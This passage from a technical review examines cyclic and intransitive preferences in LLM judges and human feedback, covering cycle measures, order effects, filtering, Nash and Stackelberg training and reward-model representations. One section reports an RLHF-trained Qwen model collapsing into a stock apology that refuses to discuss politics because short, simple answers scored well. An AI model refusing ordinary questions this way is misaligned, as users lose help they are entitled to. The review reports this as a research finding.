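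| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 responses to each of 805 prompts | Prompts with a cycle | 0.25% to 1.99% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 responses to each of 805 prompts | Responses in a loop of wins or ties | 68.0% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 325 to 698 cases in each of 4 datasets | Sets of three that form a cycle | Fewest for Llama in all 4 datasets |
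| Chawla and colleagues | 7 open-weight models | 50 items in each of 4 tasks | Violations of strong stochastic transitivity | More than one noisy ordering explains, in nearly all cases |

The judges in the first two studies are several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The measures also differ too much for the percentages to be compared.

Xu and colleagues picked four groups of three language models, some with similar and some with very different win rates. Each judge compared the three models' responses to each prompt two at a time, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probability of choosing each response. Both judges formed cycles far less often than a judge choosing at random, which would form them on 25% of prompts.

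Their main results, 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 20.9% to 22.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, are much higher than the rates in the table. For these results, the researchers treat any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they count a violation when the judge prefers A to B but finds both tied with C. That can happen even if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A has a 53% chance of beating B, and C's score lies halfway between theirs. A then has a 51.5% chance of beating C, and C has the same chance of beating B. Both count as ties, so the researchers would record a violation.

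The 68% that Yu and colleagues report isn't a cycle rate either. They recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of two responses changed the judge's choice. They counted a response as non-transitive if a chain of wins or ties led from it through other responses and back to it, but excluded groups of only two responses and groups in which every pair was tied.

This measure can reach 100% even when there are no cycles of wins. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that it ties each response with the next. The ties link all seven responses in both directions, so all seven count as non-transitive. One reversed comparison can also bring the measure to 100%. If the seventh response beats the first and the other 20 comparisons follow the ranking, all seven again count as non-transitive, although only five of the 35 sets of three responses are cyclic.

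Pokharel and colleagues use a measure that Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940. If a judge has compared every pair among $n$ items, and item $i$ has won $s_i$ comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}$$

A triple without a cycle contains exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with $s_i$ wins beats both others in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples. Summing $\binom{s_i}{2}$ over all items therefore counts the triples without a cycle. The coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. On a long list, at most about a quarter of all triples can be cyclic. Random choices also make about a quarter of them cyclic, so a judge that chooses at random has a $\zeta$ close to zero.

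The cases came from records of people seeking housing in St. Louis and of patients arriving at an emergency department. Llama had the fewest cycles in all four datasets, and Qwen had the most in three of them. But when the researchers repeated the process and combined each run's choices into a ranking, Qwen's rankings changed the least. A model's choices can therefore contain many cycles and still produce nearly the same ranking each time.

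Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases, $n$, grew. They conclude that the judges' errors don't follow a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, in which the share would fall in proportion to $1/n^2$. However, they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same data. A random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever produced the choices, so the constant share isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

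The violations that Chawla and colleagues measure don't have to be cycles, but one of their examples is a cycle. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

### Order, near-ties and changing criteria

A judge may choose the first or last response regardless of its content. Zhao and colleagues found that swapping two options changed GPT-4o's choice on about a third of pairs. To test whether this causes cycles, Xu and colleagues separated the prompts where swapping the responses never changed the judge's choice from those where it did. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three most similar models, its choices were stable on 217 prompts, and only one of these had a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588.

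They conclude that order effects contribute to cycles but aren't the only cause. The single cycle among the stable prompts is weak evidence for another cause. The comparison also doesn't isolate order effects. The order of two responses is most likely to matter when they are close in quality, so the 588 prompts probably also contain more near-ties.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was far more sensitive than GPT-4-Turbo to the order of the two responses, which affected at least one comparison on over 96% of prompts. Yet it formed about as few cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging over both orders cancelled this effect and left other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses. A judge that always chooses the longer response never forms a cycle, so a low cycle rate isn't evidence of good judgment.

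Near-ties probably contribute to cycles too. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 0.25% of prompts when the three models being compared had very different win rates, and on 2.86% when their win rates were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences did not show this pattern. But win rates are averages, and two equally strong models can give very different answers to the same prompt. A more direct test would measure how close the individual responses are.

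Near-ties may cause inconsistency in another way on the exam questions. Of the five models Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the lowest transitivity score, although when asked for a ranking it put the correct answer first more often than the others did (84% of the time). Each question has one correct option out of four, so three of the six pairwise comparisons are between wrong answers, and a model may have no good reason to prefer one wrong answer to another.

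A judge can also apply several criteria that conflict. Yu and colleagues give an example with three responses that differ in rigour, vividness and richness:

| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Second | Third |
| B | Second | Third | First |
| C | Third | First | Second |

If the judge chooses whichever response is better on two of the three criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle comes from applying the same rule every time. Yu and colleagues don't measure how many of the judge's cycles arise this way and how many come from near-ties.

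Xu and colleagues tried to hold the criteria constant by giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist for each prompt. When it compared the three similar models, its preferences formed cycles on 23 prompts both with and without the checklist. The checklists may have been too coarse to settle close comparisons. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made its choices less sensitive to the order of the responses, but the number of prompts with a transitivity violation rose to 47. This increase suggests that reducing order effects isn't enough to make a judge's preferences transitive.

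Chawla and colleagues controlled for order more strictly by repeating their test using only choices made with the same wording and order. They found significant violations for every model and task. This fits their view that a language model mixes several consistent rankings. A statistical model with up to five such rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as one with a single ranking.

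The orderings might reflect different values on moral questions, but some of the same inconsistencies appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its inferred orderings, and 41st in the most common one. Almost 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. The researchers call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings.

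### Filtering out cycles

Developers also train smaller models on a large judge model's choices to evaluate responses more cheaply. Yu and colleagues argue that the smaller models learn the judge's contradictions, and they propose a way to remove these contradictions from the training data.

For each prompt, the filter builds a tournament graph, with a point for every response and an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison (or arrows both ways for a tie). It groups responses that are connected by loops, then ranks the responses within each group by their number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties. It keeps only the judgments that agree with the resulting order, about 80% of the data.

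Like the ranked-pairs method, the filter keeps all of a Condorcet winner's victories, but it may delete good comparisons among the other responses. In the earlier example, where the seventh response beats the first, the first and second responses have five wins each, and the sixth and seventh have one each. The filter removes the seventh's odd win over the first. It also removes the first's win over the second and the sixth's win over the seventh, because each of these pairs is tied on wins and the judge had to name a winner, so its judgment can't match the tie.

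The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full data and on the filtered data. Filtering reduced the share of responses in loops from 64.3% to 50.5% on average, compared with 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max, the judge that supplied the training data. Deleting a random 20% of the data instead had little effect, so the improvement depended on which comparisons the filter removed.

There is much less evidence that the filter made the evaluator agree more with people. Its average agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about 15 labels in a test set of 2,500. Agreement improved for four of the five training sets and stayed the same for the other. Removing cycles makes an evaluator's rankings more consistent, but they can still differ from people's.

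Yu and colleagues describe the deleted comparisons as low quality and note that even human annotators agree on such tasks only 65.7% of the time. But people may disagree because they want different things from a response. Suppose three readers compare the responses in the example above. One cares only about rigour, another about vividness and the third about richness. Their majority votes form the same cycle as the judge's choices. Each response has one win, so the filter treats all three as tied and deletes every comparison between them. An evaluator trained on the remaining data would get no information about the conflict. The risk of losing real preferences is greatest if developers apply the filter to human majority votes, where a cycle may accurately record what people want.

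### One judge's cycles and a population's

A cycle in one judge's choices is an individual inconsistency, whereas a Condorcet cycle can arise among annotators who are all consistent. A judge that is sensitive to the order in which responses are shown can produce a cycle even if everyone in a population ranks three responses A > B > C, and a judge that always follows one ranking produces none even if the population's majorities form a cycle. The cycle rate of a model judge is therefore not an estimate of how often human majorities form cycles, and could be higher or lower.

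Chawla and colleagues propose that a model follows one of several orderings each time it answers. Its repeated choices are then somewhat like votes from different people, and the totals can form a Condorcet cycle. The totals would resemble those of a real vote only if the model used each ordering about as often as people hold it.

For the moral dilemmas, the models' choices can be roughly compared with people's. Chawla and colleagues infer three orderings from the human data. The most common, with a weight of 59%, tends to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, tends to protect doctors and executives, and the third has the remaining 15%. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed a single ordering similar to the most common human one. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, followed more than one ordering, none of which matched either of the two main human ones.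 Asking either model repeatedly would have misrepresented how people were divided.

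## Training experiments with cyclic preferences

Published feedback rarely shows whether a prompt has a Condorcet winner, which makes it hard to study what training does when there is none. Researchers can instead construct the preferences themselves, so they know the right answer before they train a model.

### Three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes the simplest of these experiments. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. To produce each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two colours and one member of a simulated population, then recorded which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model on these comparisons with ordinary RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), a form of Nash learning. Neither method used a KL penalty.

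| Simulated population | Condorcet winner | RLHF's answer | SPO's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| The same five people, with green added (the colour example) | Blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | None | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

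SPO draws several responses from the current model and rewards each one with the average share of people who prefer it to the others. If the model starts by naming all three colours equally often, red, which has the highest Borda score, gets the highest reward. But green gets a very low reward, so it becomes rare. Once green makes up less than a fifth of the model's answers, blue gets a higher reward than red, and training moves the model towards blue. A reward model can't make this correction, because its scores stay fixed while the language model changes.

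The two methods also differed in ways unrelated to voting. SPO trained for 30 epochs and read the shares directly from the dataset, whereas RLHF trained for four and learned a reward model. These differences probably don't explain the result with a Condorcet winner, since RLHF itself switched from blue to red when the researchers added green, as the theory predicts.

The researchers gave SPO an extra incentive to vary its answers and made a tenth of each training batch an even mix of the three colours. These choices matter more for the cycle because both push the model towards equal thirds, which is also the maximal lottery for a symmetric cycle. A cycle with unequal majorities would be a better test. In the earlier example, the maximal lottery gives one response 60% and the others 20% each, so a method that only kept its answers varied would not match it.

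RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary. The three colours should have equal scores, but with about 683 comparisons per pair, sampling error alone typically separates two fitted scores by about 0.06. Without a KL penalty, even a gap that small is enough for training to give one colour all the probability.

Whether this is a failure depends on the standard. The researchers concede that a strict Condorcet winner may be rare among all the texts a language model could write, and suggest that any response in the Smith set would be adequate. In the cycle, all three colours belong to the Smith set, so a model that always says green meets this standard. In the colour example, the Smith set contains only blue, so a model that says red does not.

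### The same people, different comparisons

The colour experiments drew every pair equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* uses three types of annotator to show that the outcome can also depend on which pairs the developers collect. The types rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If they make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, then 65% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

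The table shows the Bradley–Terry scores that fit different selections of these people's comparisons, assuming enough labels to remove sampling error. The lowest score is set to zero.

| Comparisons in the dataset | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0 | B |
| A with C half as often as the other pairs | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0 | A |
| No comparisons of A with C | 1.72 | 1.10 | 0 | A |
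| No comparisons of A with B | 0 | 1.50 | 0.41 | B |
| No comparisons of B with C | 0.62 | 0 | 1.02 | C |

Any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is missing from the data, even though people's preferences stay the same. Just halving the number of comparisons between A and C is enough to move A ahead of B. The fits with a missing pair are the most confident and the least accurate. Without comparisons of A and C, the reward model predicts that 85% of people prefer A to C, when only 40% do.

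If the preference model is accurate, the result of Nash learning depends only on the population's preferences. It gives A a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Stackelberg learning trains two policies, a Leader that writes a response and a Follower that reads it and writes another that people should prefer. The Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Given these replies, the Leader chooses A, because 40% of people still prefer A to the response that beats it, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C.

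The paper's argument for the Follower is that a user who dislikes the first response can ask for another. If the three types are equally common and the Leader chooses at random, a user whose favourite is A sees it within two responses 67% of the time and always within three. With independent draws from the Nash solution, the user would see A within two responses 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. So if users can keep asking, cyclic preferences don't have to be resolved with a single compromise.

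### Five criteria as five annotators

The main experiments in *Stackelberg Learning* use majorities of reward models fitted to human ratings, not majorities of people. The researchers took 11,826 dialogues from HelpSteer2, in which people had rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each criterion, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better. They then treated the five models as annotators, so one response beats another if at least three models score it higher.

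To look for cycles, they generated 20 new responses to each validation prompt and used reward models to compare every pair. On 57% of the prompts, the majority preferences formed at least one cycle. No person has rated these responses, and HelpSteer2 itself has only two responses per prompt, so the 57% doesn't measure cycles in the dataset. The reward models are also often wrong, with accuracy on validation data ranging from 59% for coherence to 78% for verbosity.

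The 57% is also lower than chance would produce. If five annotators ranked 20 responses at random, about 79 of the 1,140 sets of three responses would be cyclic on average, so nearly every prompt would have a cycle. The researchers counted almost 19 million cycles, but nearly all came from the 2.5% of prompts that had at least 1,000 each. A few reversed majorities in a long list can create a great many overlapping cycles.

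They used the same five reward models to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B with an RLHF algorithm, a Nash learning algorithm and their own method. The table shows how often each criterion's reward model preferred the trained model's response to the original Qwen model's.

| Criterion | RLHF | Nash learning | Stackelberg Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 32.2% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Correctness | 38.8% | 63.3% | 67.0% |
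| Coherence | 52.1% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| Low complexity | 89.2% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Low verbosity | 84.6% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| Average | 59.4% | 72.6% | 73.8% |

The RLHF model learned to give the same short apology for being unable to discuss politics. That response is simple and brief, so it does well on two criteria, but it is of little use. The other two methods avoided this collapse, and their first responses were about equally good in direct comparison.

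However, cycles may not have caused RLHF's collapse. The RLHF algorithm maximised the average of the five scores, and complexity and verbosity offered the largest gains. Averaging scores this way could produce the same bad result for a single person who cared about all five criteria. A fairer test of the theory would have fitted one reward model to comparisons decided by the five models' votes, then reported results separately for prompts with and without cycles.

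The Follower did better still, beating the original model 80% of the time and the Nash model 59% of the time. But it receives a draft before it writes, so its advantage may come from having a second attempt as well as from how it handles cycles.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on choices made by another language model rather than by people. They then tested it on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares responses. After a correction for length, the Leader won 35.0% of comparisons and the Follower 44.6%, while a model that started from the same checkpoint but learned from fixed comparisons won 33.4%. Without the correction, that model won the most, at 40.2%, compared with 25.6% for the Leader and 34.5% for the Follower. These results suggest that the method works at a larger scale, but they don't measure how often people's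 preferences form cycles.

### Representations that hide cycles

A reward model may also fail to distinguish two different responses. It converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a more detailed embedding helps the model in one way and hurts it in another.

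Let $\bar p$ be the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from this one. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of a model that predicts every $\bar p$ exactly, the loss of a reward model exceeds it by

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

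The embedding loss measures the preference differences that the embedding erases, and the agreement cost measures how badly scores fit the preferences that remain.

If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote, the preferences form a cycle. If the embedding merges A and C, the merged response wins two-thirds of its votes against B in one case and one-third in the other, which averages to an even split. The merged data no longer show the cycle, and equal scores fit them perfectly. If the three responses are equally common and the two in each comparison are drawn independently, the embedding loss is 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero. An embedding that separates all three responses reveals the cycle, so the embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.038.

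The total is the same in both cases. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on it:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*\ \ge\ 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p-\tilde p)^2\big]+\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\Big)^2\bar P^{\,\delta}$$

Here $\bar P^{\,\delta}$ is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a visible cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, weighting each cycle by the smallest $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ among its pairs. The bound applies to scores that never predict a more lopsided vote than $\tilde p$. For the fully visible cycle, the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true value.

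They conclude that very coarse and very detailed embeddings can both be worse than intermediate ones. The formula alone doesn't support that conclusion. If a detailed embedding preserves everything in a coarse one, a reward model using it can still give every response the same score as before. So with a flexible enough scoring function and complete optimisation, the extra detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same data. It can still hurt performance on new data, but that would be ordinary overfitting, which doesn't require cycles.

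The researchers measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on human ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgments from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with language models. In all three datasets, the loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became more detailed, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If each embedding preserves the one before it, the best possible total can't rise, so any increase must come from something else, such as incomplete optimisation. In part of the experiment, the scores came from a language model that the researchers kept fixed, so the scores couldn't adapt.

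Only MT-Bench concerns responses from language models, and its rising agreement cost isn't evidence that it contains Condorcet cycles. The profile with three 60% majorities has no cycle, but its agreement cost is about 0.0015. Sampling error can also raise the agreement cost without a cycle. Errors in the recorded votes average out when an embedding merges many responses, but when it separates them, each pair depends on fewer votes, so the agreement cost can rise even if the population's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

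Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds of training in which the language model shifts towards high-scoring responses and the reward model learns from the new responses. They prove that this process can settle only when all the responses the language model still gives have the same score, an outcome they call degenerate. But a language model that always gives the Condorcet winner also satisfies this condition, because it gives only one response.

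### General preference models

If cycles are common in human feedback, a model that compares two responses directly should predict people's choices better than a model that must give each response its own score. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained both kinds of model on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant. They then used each kind to train language models with different training objectives and KL penalty weights, and measured how often the trained models beat the initial model.

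| | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy of the pairwise model | 85.2% | 80.5% |
| Best win rate after training with the Bradley–Terry model | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Best win rate after training with the pairwise model | 69.9% | 65.1% |

The pairwise model was 3.8 percentage points more accurate on HH-RLHF and 2.3 points less accurate on OpenAssistant. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the difference to the fact that OpenAssistant includes a ranking of all the responses to a prompt and HH-RLHF does not. A ranking rules out cycles, but it doesn't imply that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

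The accuracies also measure agreement with a judge model rather than with people. The researchers replaced the human labels with the judge's so that they could use the same judge to evaluate the trained models. The judge matched the original labels only about 69% of the time, and the researchers made its preferences more extreme, turning a 60% probability into 88%. The judge also read both responses at once, which may have made it easier for another pairwise model to imitate.

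Cycles can't explain the advantage on HH-RLHF, because that dataset has only two responses per prompt. The pairwise model must have learned something else more easily, perhaps because it can check two responses against each other for errors or missing details.

Even with several responses per prompt, better accuracy than a Bradley–Terry model wouldn't prove that cycles exist. In the colour example, a Bradley–Terry model predicts red over blue, red over green and blue over green. If all pairs are equally common, it correctly predicts 67% of individual choices. A pairwise model that predicts blue over red gets 73% right, although the majorities form no cycle. Comparing accuracy can also miss real departures from the Bradley–Terry model. With three 60% majorities, both models predict the same winner for every pair, so their accuracy is the same.

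Researchers could separate these explanations by training both models on unaltered human votes, finding sets of three responses where the pairwise model predicts a cycle, and asking new annotators to vote on those sets. If the predicted cycles came only from errors in a flexible model, the new majorities would seldom form the same cycles.

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, the choice of preference model made little difference to the trained language models' win rates, which depended much more on how well the optimisation succeeded. Even when they used the judge itself to guide training, the best win rates were 68.4% and 66.7%. A developer may therefore gain nothing from a more general preference model if the language model is too hard to train.

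### Win rates and contested prompts

People like models trained with ordinary RLHF, but that does not show that most prompts have a Condorcet winner and that RLHF finds it. Developers usually measure success by win rate against a baseline, which can favour the wrong response. In the colour example, suppose the baseline always answers green. RLHF's answer, red, would win every vote against it, while the Condorcet winner, blue, would win only 60%. The benchmark would rank RLHF above a method that returns the Condorcet winner.

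Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under their conditions, any evaluation based on preference data alone must be some form of win rate against a chosen opponent. The choice of opponent can affect which model is best unless the Bradley–Terry model holds. Against a baseline that always says red, blue wins 60% of the votes and another red response ties.

Contested prompts also have little effect on an average win rate. Suppose they make up 5% of a benchmark, and RLHF's responses to them get 40% of the vote against the Condorcet winner. If the RLHF model and a model that outputs the Condorcet winner are equally good on all other prompts, RLHF's overall win rate is 49.5%. Even on a benchmark as large as AlpacaEval, with 805 prompts, that half-point difference would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The average also wouldn't show how badly the model served people on the contested prompts.
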